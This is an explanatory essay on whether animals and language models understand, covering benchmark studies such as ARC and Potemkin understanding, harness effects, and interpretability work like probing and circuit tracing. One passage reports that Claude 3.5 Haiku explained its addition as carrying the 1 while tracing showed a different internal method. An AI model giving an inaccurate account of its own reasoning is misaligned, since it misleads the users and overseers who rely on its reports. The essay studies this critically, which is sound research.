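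In a stronger test, an animal that understands might succeed 80 per cent of the time, while one with a habit would succeed only 10 per cent of the time. A success multiplies the odds of understanding by 8. The table gives the resulting probability of understanding for a sceptic who starts at 10 per cent and for an open-minded person who starts at 50 per cent.

| | Sceptic | Open mind |
|---|---|---|
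| At the start | 10% | 50% |
| After one push from the further end with a harmless trap | 9% | 48% |
| After one success on the stronger test instead | 47% | 89% |
| After a second success on a different, equally strong test | 88% | 98% |

The canon matters a great deal in the second row, where the two people still disagree about as much as they did at the start, and much less in the last row. A default is therefore mainly a substitute for good tests, and the first step in settling a disagreement over an animal is to look for a test for which the two explanations predict different results.

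This may be harder than it sounds. In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, written twenty years after his book on chimpanzees, Povinelli (2020) concludes that his field is stuck on problems it has largely failed to acknowledge. The figures of 80 and 10 per cent are also invented, and in a real case people would dispute them. A sceptic could say that a clever enough habit would pass more often, but she would then have to specify the habit, and an experimenter could change the task so that this habit fails.

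## What machine behaviour shows about understanding

Tony could open the gate but could not explain how. A *language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a clear explanation of how a latch works without ever having opened one. We need to know roughly how the model produced that explanation before we can judge how strongly it counts as evidence of understanding.

### Learning to predict text

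Training starts with a great deal of text, mostly written by people. The model reads a passage up to some point and estimates how likely each possible next word is. (It actually works with *tokens*, which may be whole words or parts of them.) Suppose the passage is "Tony lifted the latch and ran through the", and the model gives "door" a probability of 60 per cent and "gate" 30 per cent. The next word turns out to be "gate". There is a score behind each probability, and training pushes every score up or down in proportion to

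outcome − probability

where the outcome is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for all the others. So the push on "gate" is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7 upwards, and the push on "door" is 0.6 downwards. To bring this about, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal connections, of which there are billions, and then moves on to the next word.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule makes the same kind of correction, but its prediction is only a single number. A language model assigns probabilities to many thousands of possible tokens, so it expects something in particular, as Hobhouse thought the dog must expect a rabbit.

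At this stage the model only predicts. Its guess doesn't affect what comes next, because somebody has already written the passage, whereas Tony learned by putting his head somewhere and seeing what happened. The next stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, is more like Tony's education. Developers give the model problems with answers that a program can check, and it writes several attempts at each. In one common method, training makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* credits both prediction training and reinforcement learning, along with work on making the model do what people intend.

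In this second stage, reward strengthens whatever the model did on the way to a right answer. Thorndike saw the same effect in cats, which became more likely to lick themselves after he let them out for doing so. If the model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, that reasoning becomes more likely too.

However, the model's connections usually stop changing once developers release it. When a user teaches it the rules of a new game, it must learn them from the conversation, which is nothing like Tony's three weeks of practice. Training did not stamp in those rules, though it may have stamped in the ability to learn them this way.

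The text makes a bigger difference. Nobody explained the gate to Tony, but a model's training text includes explanations from repair manuals, physics textbooks and parents telling children why the door sticks. The people who wrote or spoke them had already picked out the bar and the lip of the catch, named them, and described how one has to move past the other. Keeping track of which part moves which helps a model predict a repair manual well, though it can predict a familiar sentence just from having met it often. A model can therefore acquire the results of analysis much as Tony acquired his habit, by having its expectations corrected. Morgan and Hobhouse, who studied animals that could not read, had no word for this.

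### Morgan's test of description

Morgan took a speaker's description of a relation as proof that she perceived it, because he assumed she had found it by reflecting on her own experience. That is a fair assumption about a child who has carried the knobbed stick. A model has never carried one, but it has processed many sentences by people who have carried something similar. It may be repeating what they said, like the lodger who says "It's because the door has dropped" because he heard the householder say so.

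The model may still grasp the relation. Most of what people know about volcanoes or the Roman army also comes from other people's descriptions, and we credit a student with understanding volcanoes even if she has never seen an eruption. But a fluent description of the latch doesn't show that a model has analysed it, because a model that had only learned the usual sentences about latches would also describe it fluently.

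A model's description is still some evidence of understanding if the model could not have found it in its training text, as with a description of a puzzle invented last week. We can also check whether the model does what its description implies. Morgan's boy of five or six could perform a familiar task but was puzzled when asked to put it into words. With language models, researchers have had to look for the opposite failure, in which the model describes a task correctly but cannot perform it.

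### Right definitions and wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

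Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every possible example 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that gets them all right is correct everywhere. A machine's interpretation might be correct on the whole keystone and still go wrong elsewhere, if no human would interpret the concept that way. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the villages with nothing behind their fronts.

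"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it had to say whether examples fitted the concept, produce an example under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with words that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they did not.

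The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both producing and editing. The researchers doubled the classification error rate so that pure guessing would score 1. The models actually got about 28 per cent of the classifications wrong, which is still a lot for concepts they had just defined.

The models might have had mistaken but consistent ideas, like the man with the haiku, or Tony when he cut across to the wrong side for the ball. To check, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether what it had produced was an example. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about a third of the time.

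The main weakness of the study is that no people took the tests. Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether the tasks might be too hard for people too, and replied with examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. These examples are convincing, but they do not show how often people would fail the tasks. Many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one. The models also had to spot psychological biases in posts from a Reddit forum, and a person who knows the textbook definitions might miss some too.

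Another objection is that a definition alone is a poor keystone, since we would not trust a student who could only define the quadratic formula. The researchers added correct classifications to the keystone and found that models that passed this harder test did only modestly better on ten further questions. This answers the objection fairly well for these models, but they are now old. Two of the models that work through a problem before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, already gave inconsistent answers only about 2 per cent of the time, though DeepSeek-R1 still failed more than half of the editing tasks.

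### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A second line of research uses puzzles in which familiar sentences help the model less. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which François Chollet published in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Programs did badly for years, until a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent at its highest setting.

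*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced a set of easier puzzles on basic concepts such as "inside and outside". It warns that a program may solve a counting puzzle without counting, so one right answer does not show that it can count elsewhere. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, where *performance* means what someone does on the test and *competence* means the ability the test is supposed to measure. They gave 480 of these puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for the rule in plain words as well as the finished grid.

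The models usually received each grid as rows of numbers, each standing for a colour. In one puzzle the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appeared least often and choose the one with the second-lowest number. This rule fit all the demonstrations and gave the right answer, but it ignored which colour was in the middle. The researchers classed such rules as correct but unintended, and separated them from rules that did not fit the demonstrations.

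| | Right answers from number grids | Share of these with an unintended or incorrect rule | Right answers from pictures | Intended rule from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | about 7% (from pictures) | 73% | not known |

On number grids, o3 did as well as people, but it gave the wrong kind of rule for more than a quarter of its right answers. Thorndike's monkey No. 1 had likewise responded correctly while probably watching the wrong feature of the cards. Unlike the monkey, the models could state their rules, and in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers examined, the grid matched the stated rule. So the models probably did not just make up the rules afterwards.

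The comparison with people is less secure. For about 19 per cent of people's right answers, the rule they gave was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these had been unintended rules, the human figure would be 26 per cent instead of 7, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since some people probably didn't bother to write a clear sentence, but the real gap could be much smaller than the table suggests. People also saw colours, which have no natural order, while the models saw numbers, which do. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take the same shortcuts if they were given numbers, and that nobody has tested this. But they point out that others have treated high scores on number grids as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

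A model also does not always use the same kind of rule for a given puzzle. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, the rule fell into the same class every time in only about 55 per cent of cases.

The right-hand columns of the table show the reverse problem. When given pictures, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often got the size of the grid wrong, so a test that counted only correct grids would have underestimated what they had worked out. Newer models still do badly on visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 per cent of a set of such tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 per cent, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Asking a model to count regions in a picture may be an unfair test of whether it understands counting, just as a puzzle box with a hidden bolt was an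 unfair test of a kitten.

### Newer models and more questions

If somebody has really learned a rule, she should be able to use it in several ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, combined the two kinds of test by setting five extra tasks for each ARC puzzle. The model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- say which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- produce a new pair
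- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 84 and 89 per cent of the original puzzles in the usual way. But these three models and two others passed all five extra tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles. In one case GPT-5.4 solved the puzzle and then failed all five.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 85 per cent chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). Judging the pairs of grids was particularly strict, since one mistake in five counted as a failure. The researchers generally used low-effort settings to save money, and they did not test a group of people on the five tasks. But arithmetic does not explain their finding that models often contradicted a rule even after writing a correct program for it.

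The original puzzles have been public for years, and the developers of o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained them on ARC training puzzles. A model may already know a puzzle, or many like it. The researchers wrote 50 new puzzles to avoid this, and the models passed all five tasks on these only 1 to 8 per cent of the time. Familiarity may explain part of the difference between the old and new results, but the researchers also think the new puzzles are harder.

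In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate new puzzles rather than reuse old ones. They made 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each, because a solver with the wrong rule may get one grid right by luck but is unlikely to get all ten. They tested only models that anyone can download, and did not require them to state their rules. The best model solved an average of 63.5 per cent of the grids. Every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

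Getting all ten grids in a puzzle right is a hard test, since a model with an independent 63.5 per cent chance on each grid would do it only about once in a hundred puzzles. The successes clearly cluster by puzzle. This could be because the model found the right rule for some puzzles and not for others, or because some puzzles were just easier. The models did well on finding centres and extending lines to an edge. They did badly on counting, on ordering, and on telling same from different, where the best score was 44 per cent. Most animals also find sameness a hard relation to match.

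### Games without instructions

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. The best evidence about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation replaced its earlier puzzles with these games because models that reason before answering had made great progress on ARC and then on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of similar puzzles. When the games came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

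According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to a game, and 99.9 per cent with another. In the standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward as it plays. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. Astra scored 96.7 per cent in this second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is higher than Astra's best score in the standard harness. TNW also criticises a comparison it had itself published between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol had used the standard harness.

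The change of harness shows that a score can fall far short of what a model can do. A person who lost her train of thought after every move, and had only her notes to go on, would also play badly. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar improvement for Sol. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but the later results from ARC Prize support its explanation.

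A harness can also supply understanding that the model lacks. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness. It scored 97.1 per cent on a game its builders knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one, so most of the understanding behind the first score presumably came from the builders. The harness that helped Astra, by contrast, manages its memory and contains no strategy for any particular game.

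### What success on a new game rules out

ARC Prize does not publish the games it used for these scores, so Astra could hardly have memorised the solutions. It did not find them by slow trial and error either. In the second harness it used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Thorndike's cat, by comparison, was still cutting its escape time after sixteen trials in the same box. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game behaves, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they won.

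Astra invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record where things were, which control did what, and the order in which to lengthen or shorten various parts. In the standard harness, it relied mainly on such notes to use earlier discoveries, so they probably guided its moves. An experimenter could test this by secretly changing a note and checking whether the next moves change to match. Astra's note-taking is much closer to Morgan's "reason" than anything Tony did, because the model separated out relations, expressed them in symbols and combined them into a plan.

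We do not know how new these games were to Astra. It may have practised on many similar ones and be applying old lessons to parallel cases, as Hobhouse thought animals did. Most of the human players had presumably played games before too, so practice does not disqualify Astra, but it affects how much we can conclude. ARC Prize also notes that the games have unchanging rules and fixed goals, unlike most of life. It calls the result a major advance but does not claim that Astra can acquire any skill a person can. A model that understands a game's controls might also still fail to tell same from different in a picture.

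### Holding machines to human standards

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that critics often hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. His paper *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* discusses four common complaints about neural networks, which include language models. Critics say that these networks need too much data, break down too easily, cannot be understood from outside, and find ways to collect the reward without solving the problem. An earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word *anthropofabulation* for judging other minds against an inflated picture of our own. Buckner argues that researchers have examined the machine's score very sceptically but have paid much less attention to how they chose and scored the human performance they compare it with.

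In the trap-tube experiments, Povinelli treated the chimpanzee Megan's habit as evidence against her understanding before anyone had found that students do the same. The Potemkin study also lacks a human comparison. Its argument depends on people misunderstanding concepts in a few orderly ways and machines misunderstanding them in other ways, but the researchers measured only the machines.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied human mistakes on ARC. They started with a short program for the correct rule of each puzzle and searched for small changes that would make it produce a wrong answer somebody had given. They succeeded for about half of the wrong answers. On the puzzles with hand-written programs, the changed programs were 19 per cent shorter than the originals, against 5 per cent when the same search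 was run on right answers, so people seem to have used rules that were too simple. About a fifth of the reproduced mistakes came from rules that worked for some of the demonstrations and not others, often only for the first one or two. In one puzzle where the correct rule was to choose the rarest object, people seem to have chosen the rightmost, which fits the first two demonstrations but not the third.

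The same search reproduced about half of the models' mistakes, and these had the same general character. They were less marked when the models put more effort into reasoning. This weakens the claim that machines misunderstand in ways foreign to us, at least for ARC. But the method can only find mistakes close to the correct rule, so any really strange ones would be in the other half.

Buckner's argument does not show that machines think as we do. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a paper in which the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues looked at networks that recognise objects about as well as people do. They found remarkably little evidence that the networks do so in the same way people do, and called for severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. Bowers and Buckner can both be right, because a machine might understand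 something by a process unlike ours.

We therefore need to be able to criticise a rule for something other than not being human. Claude's rule about the second-lowest code number would be bad even if a person had thought of it, because it stops working if somebody numbers the colours differently, which doesn't change the puzzle.

### Which process is lower in a machine

To apply Morgan's canon to a machine, we have to decide which of its processes are lower. Morgan counted processes as lower if they develop earlier. In a dog or a child, acting on experience comes before analysis, and describing relations in words comes later still. A language model develops in nearly the opposite order. Prediction training makes it good at describing relations before it has done anything, and it may learn to use them reliably only through rewarded practice. By Morgan's reasoning, fluent description is therefore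 one of a language model's lowest processes, so under the canon we should not credit GPT-4o with understanding rhyme just because it can define it.

The canon is much less helpful when we have to choose between memory and a general rule. Suppose a model can add any two numbers from 10 to 99. It might have stored all 8,100 answers, or it might have learned to add the units and carry. Memory is lower on Morgan's scale, but storing 8,100 separate facts is a more complicated explanation than learning one short procedure. Morgan preferred the lower process anyway because of how minds had evolved, and a model has no such history. Which method a model learns first depends on the network, the examples and how long training lasts, and we have to check each case.

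Sober's argument from common ancestry doesn't justify inferring understanding from a model's behaviour either. A model is trained on human sentences but doesn't inherit a human brain, so it might produce the same sentences by a different process.

The canon does let us appeal to a higher process when we have independent evidence of it, and Astra's notes may be such evidence for games. In most other cases, it is better to follow Fitzpatrick and ask which explanation the evidence favours. Claude's puzzle about the middle colour shows how this could work. Suppose there are three colours, each appearing once, and an experimenter gives them new code numbers at random. A model that has grasped "the middle" should still be right about 95 per cent of the time, allowing for slips. One that looks for the second-lowest number will be right only when the middle colour gets that number, which happens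 one time in three.

Each right answer therefore multiplies the odds that the model has grasped the middle by nearly 3 (0.95 ÷ 0.33), and three in a row with fresh numbers multiply them by about 23. Someone who first gave it a 10 per cent chance should now give it about 72 per cent, whichever process she considers lower. Beger and colleagues have begun testing how much models rely on the usual code numbers in ARC and ARC-AGI-2, and their preliminary results suggest that the models rely on them too much.

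## What the inner workings of machines show about understanding

We have to guess what goes on in a dog's mind because, like Morgan's chronometer with the kitchen clock, we cannot open it. But researchers can open a language model, record every number it computes while it answers a question, change some of those numbers, and see whether the answer changes. They can also ask it the same question a thousand times without it learning from the repetition, which Morgan could not do with his dog Tony. The numbers are hard to interpret, though, because there are billions of them and they have no labels.

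### Reading and altering a network

Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a small language model on records of Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. They gave it only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. To test whether the model tracked the board, the researchers used *probing*. They recorded the numbers inside the network at many points in many games, then trained a much smaller program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a given square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

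A probe can find information that the network does not use. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a comparison with a climate model. A clever enough program could find the jet stream in its numbers, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Li's successful probes were also fairly complicated, so they might have been doing some of the work themselves. Neel Nanda and his colleagues later found that a very simple probe works almost perfectly if it looks for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". It only has to calculate

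score = w·x + b

where x is the list of numbers inside the network, w is a list of fixed weights and b is a constant. A high score for "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move.

Both teams also tried *intervention*, changing the network's internal numbers to represent a slightly different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. Li compares the network to a crow that listens at the window while two friends call out their moves, and then starts calling legal moves itself. The friends find seeds on its perch, laid out like the board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that fits the new arrangement.

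These methods work best when researchers already know what to look for. With *circuit tracing*, researchers try to find the steps between a question and its answer without knowing them in advance. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced parts of the model with a substitute built from 30 million *features*, many of which become active for something people can recognise, such as a particular place. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened which others.

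For example, Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", at least partly by identifying the state first rather than just recalling a memorised sentence. Researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin, which operated alongside these two steps.

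The substitute only approximates the model, so a traced circuit is a hypothesis until an intervention in the original model supports it. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. Their circuits are therefore good evidence of what can happen in a model, but not of how often it happens.

### A relation apart from its terms

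Morgan thought analysis begins when someone separates a relation from the things it relates. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for something similar in Llama3-70B, a language model made by Meta. Each problem had two complete groups of three words and a third group with the last word missing. The third word of every group repeated the first in some problems (ABA) and the second in others (ABB). The model filled in the missing word correctly 95 per cent of the time.

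The researchers chose the words at random, so the model could not rely on which words usually go together. Both patterns contain two of one word and one of another, so the model also could not tell them apart by how varied they were, a cue an animal might use when it matches pairs.

The important parts of the model here are its *attention heads*. While the model processes one word, an attention head picks out earlier words and copies information from them. (This is an engineer's use of "attention", not Morgan's.) Yang and colleagues think the heads solve an ABA problem as follows:

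1. In the early layers of the network, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the third word of each complete group with the two before it. They find the one it matches and pass on that word's position, which gives the third word a mark meaning roughly "same as the first".
2. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* find this mark in both complete groups and predict that the missing word will have it too.
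3. In the late layers, *retrieval heads* go to the first word of the unfinished group and copy it into the answer.

To test this, the researchers used pairs of problems like these:

| Pattern | First group | Second group | Unfinished group | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | dog cup dog | pen fox pen | sun hat | sun |
| ABB | cup dog dog | fox pen pen | hat sun | sun |

They ran both problems and copied the output of certain heads from the ABB run into the ABA run. If those heads carry particular words, this should make no difference, because the third words and the answers are the same in both problems. If they carry the mark "same as the second", the model should now lean towards "hat", the second word of the unfinished ABA group. The researchers measured the effect as

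(score for "hat" − score for "sun") after copying − (score for "hat" − score for "sun") before copying

For instance, if the model scored "hat" 4 points below "sun" before and 2 points above it afterwards, the effect would be 2 − (−4), or 6.

Some early heads had this effect at the third word of the complete groups, and some middle heads had it at the end of the sequence, as the researchers had predicted. In another comparison, they kept the pattern the same and swapped the last two words, and the late heads had the effect. They also disabled the heads of each kind, starting with the most influential, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they started with the least influential heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all of them to lower the probability as much.

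This is good evidence that the model represents "same as the first" in much the same way for dogs as for pens, and uses it to find the answer. The model seems to separate the relation from the particular words more fully than Morgan's observer separates colour from the rose on first noticing it. The separation is still incomplete, because the early and middle heads also carried some information about the words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this leftover information may explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. Their copying tests used only 20 problems, all of which the model had answered correctly, and involved only the relation of sameness.

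*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes how such mechanisms develop in networks trained from scratch on a similar task. Networks trained on few words and few rules first solved the task with simple statistics, and developed symbolic mechanisms only after further training. So a network can switch from statistics to symbolic mechanisms on a task it already solves, and someone who looked only at its answers might not notice.

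### Predicting orbits

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that it moves in an ellipse. Isaac Newton could explain the ellipse by a force between the planet and the sun,

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. He could also apply this law to other problems, such as the tides.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its predictions were almost perfect for solar systems outside the training data, with an R² above 0.9999 (the maximum is 1).

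The researchers then looked at its *inductive bias*, which is the way a learner tends to generalise when its examples leave several answers open. The method is easier to follow with Othello, which they also tested. They gave each board position a label of 0 or 1 at random, retrained a network on 100 labelled sequences of moves, and had it label other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that relies on the board should

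- give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board
- often give different labels to two sequences that lead to different boards.

Each score runs from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. Both are necessary because a network that gave everything the label 1 would be perfect on the first score but useless on the second.

For the planets, the researchers used masses, relative positions and relative velocities instead of the board, and the network had to learn quantities calculated from these. They compared the network with a program that received the true values. The network often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for very similar ones.

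The researchers also retrained the network to predict forces. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly, though a very simple program did well when it had the true values to work from. They next trained the network on thousands of other solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In five samples of simulated galaxies they found five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three left out distance. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)).

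We should not take these formulas too literally. The search always produces some formula, so a bizarre one may show only that the network's predictions follow no simple law.

A more serious objection is that the network may have had no way to infer the masses. A planet's mass makes almost no difference to its orbit if the sun is much heavier, but the force between them depends on it. The experiments largely deal with this. For our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which makes the mass irrelevant. For example, if a planet's greatest distance from the sun is twice its least, the scaled force should fall from 1 to ¼ as the planet moves out. In the later test, they gave the network two true forces from each new solar system, which provide enough information about the masses because the masses never change. They also trained a network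 on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body noticeably affects the other's motion. The best formula was then m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

The network may instead have learned something like Kepler's geometry. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so each followed an ellipse, and geometry was all the network needed. It could have found a principle and still failed a test for Newton's. Vafa and colleagues accept that their method can only test for a principle someone has already proposed. Retraining may also fail to bring out everything a network has learned, just as crows that ignored weight in one task could use it in another. But a principle should help with new problems, and whatever this network had learned did not help it with forces. The orbits did contain enough information. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and his colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from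 orbits, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

The Othello results also complicate the story of the crow. Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on whether it gave the same label to sequences of moves that led to the same board. Training on Othello did not improve its score, which was 0.70 with training and 0.71 without. Other types of network did improve on this measure. When the researchers retrained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. It had apparently kept only the information about the board that it needed to predict the next move.

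### A network that found a rule

Networks sometimes find a compact rule. Nanda and his colleagues trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 makes 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the network first memorised its training sums and did badly on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right.

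The network had learned to treat each number as an angle, a fraction of a full circle:

- 55 becomes 360° × 55/113, or 175.2°
- 71 becomes 360° × 71/113, or 226.2°
- together they make 401.4°, which is one full turn and 41.4°
- 41.4° is the angle for 13.

The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point. One circle would be too imprecise, since the angles for 12, 13 and 14 are only about three degrees apart. The network therefore uses five circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

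The researchers disabled either this circuit or everything else at various stages of training. They found that the circuit formed gradually while the scores on new sums were still poor. The scores shot up later, as the memorised answers disappeared. Thorndike had suspected something like this in his monkeys.

The network learned the rule only when the training program penalised large connections, which in effect penalised it for continuing to store separate answers. Vafa and colleagues used a similar penalty for their orbit network, so such a penalty does not always lead to the principle that a physicist would choose.

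### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another group finds only the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together the two groups give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

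When the researchers asked Claude how it got this answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same features as before. Claude's explanation accurately described how children learn to add, but not what it had just done. The researchers point out that Claude learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, whereas its way of adding develops because it leads to correct predictions.

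The researchers had told Claude to answer in one word, and it may really carry the 1 when it writes a sum out in steps. Its actual method is also more flexible than it sounds. The feature that adds 6 and 9 in a plain sum also becomes active in a list of academic references, when Claude predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

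Other language models also seem to add using methods not taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and they propose that the models add with a procedure similar to the 113-hour clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that also uses numbers arranged in circles. Its opening example is finding the month six months after August.

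We can sometimes detect the difference from a model's mistakes. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue that models look only one digit ahead for a carry. Suppose a model adds 147 and 255, writing the answer from left to right. The first digit should be 4, because the ones carry into the tens and the tens into the hundreds. If the model looks only at the tens, it finds 4 + 5 = 9, which isn't enough to determine whether the tens will carry. Looking one digit ahead works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for more. A person who really started with the ones and carried would not have this problem.

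Small networks trained only on addition can also have trouble with carrying. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) mentions one that adds five-digit numbers but fails on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry has to pass through four digits.

### People's reports of their own reasons

People also misreport why they did something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

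Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier set one cord swinging as if by accident, and many of them soon thought of making a pendulum. Few mentioned the hint when explaining how they got the idea, and one, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by citing a plausible cause, without having observed the real one.

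Claude seems to have done much the same, but giving a false explanation does not show that it cannot reason. Maier's professor did solve the problem. Still, an adult who has just carried a 1 on paper can usually say so, whereas Claude reported a step that the researchers found no trace of. It is fairer to compare Claude with an adult who knows that 6 and 9 make 15, since she may be no more able than Claude to explain how she got the answer.

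An explanation was already weak evidence of reasoning, because a person can copy one, as the lodger might with the sticking door. These experiments make it even weaker evidence, because people can also invent a sensible explanation that played no part in what they did.

### What a model is ready to say

A model may be able to report some of what happens inside it. Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how a small change in the model's internal state would affect its chance of producing that word, now or later. The lens averages this effect over a thousand texts, so it identifies words that the state generally disposes the model to say, though the model may not say them in a given case.

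The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It counted to five, and meanwhile the lens showed words that Claude did not write, such as "halfway" and "done", as well as words about introspection, such as "thoughts" and "consciousness".

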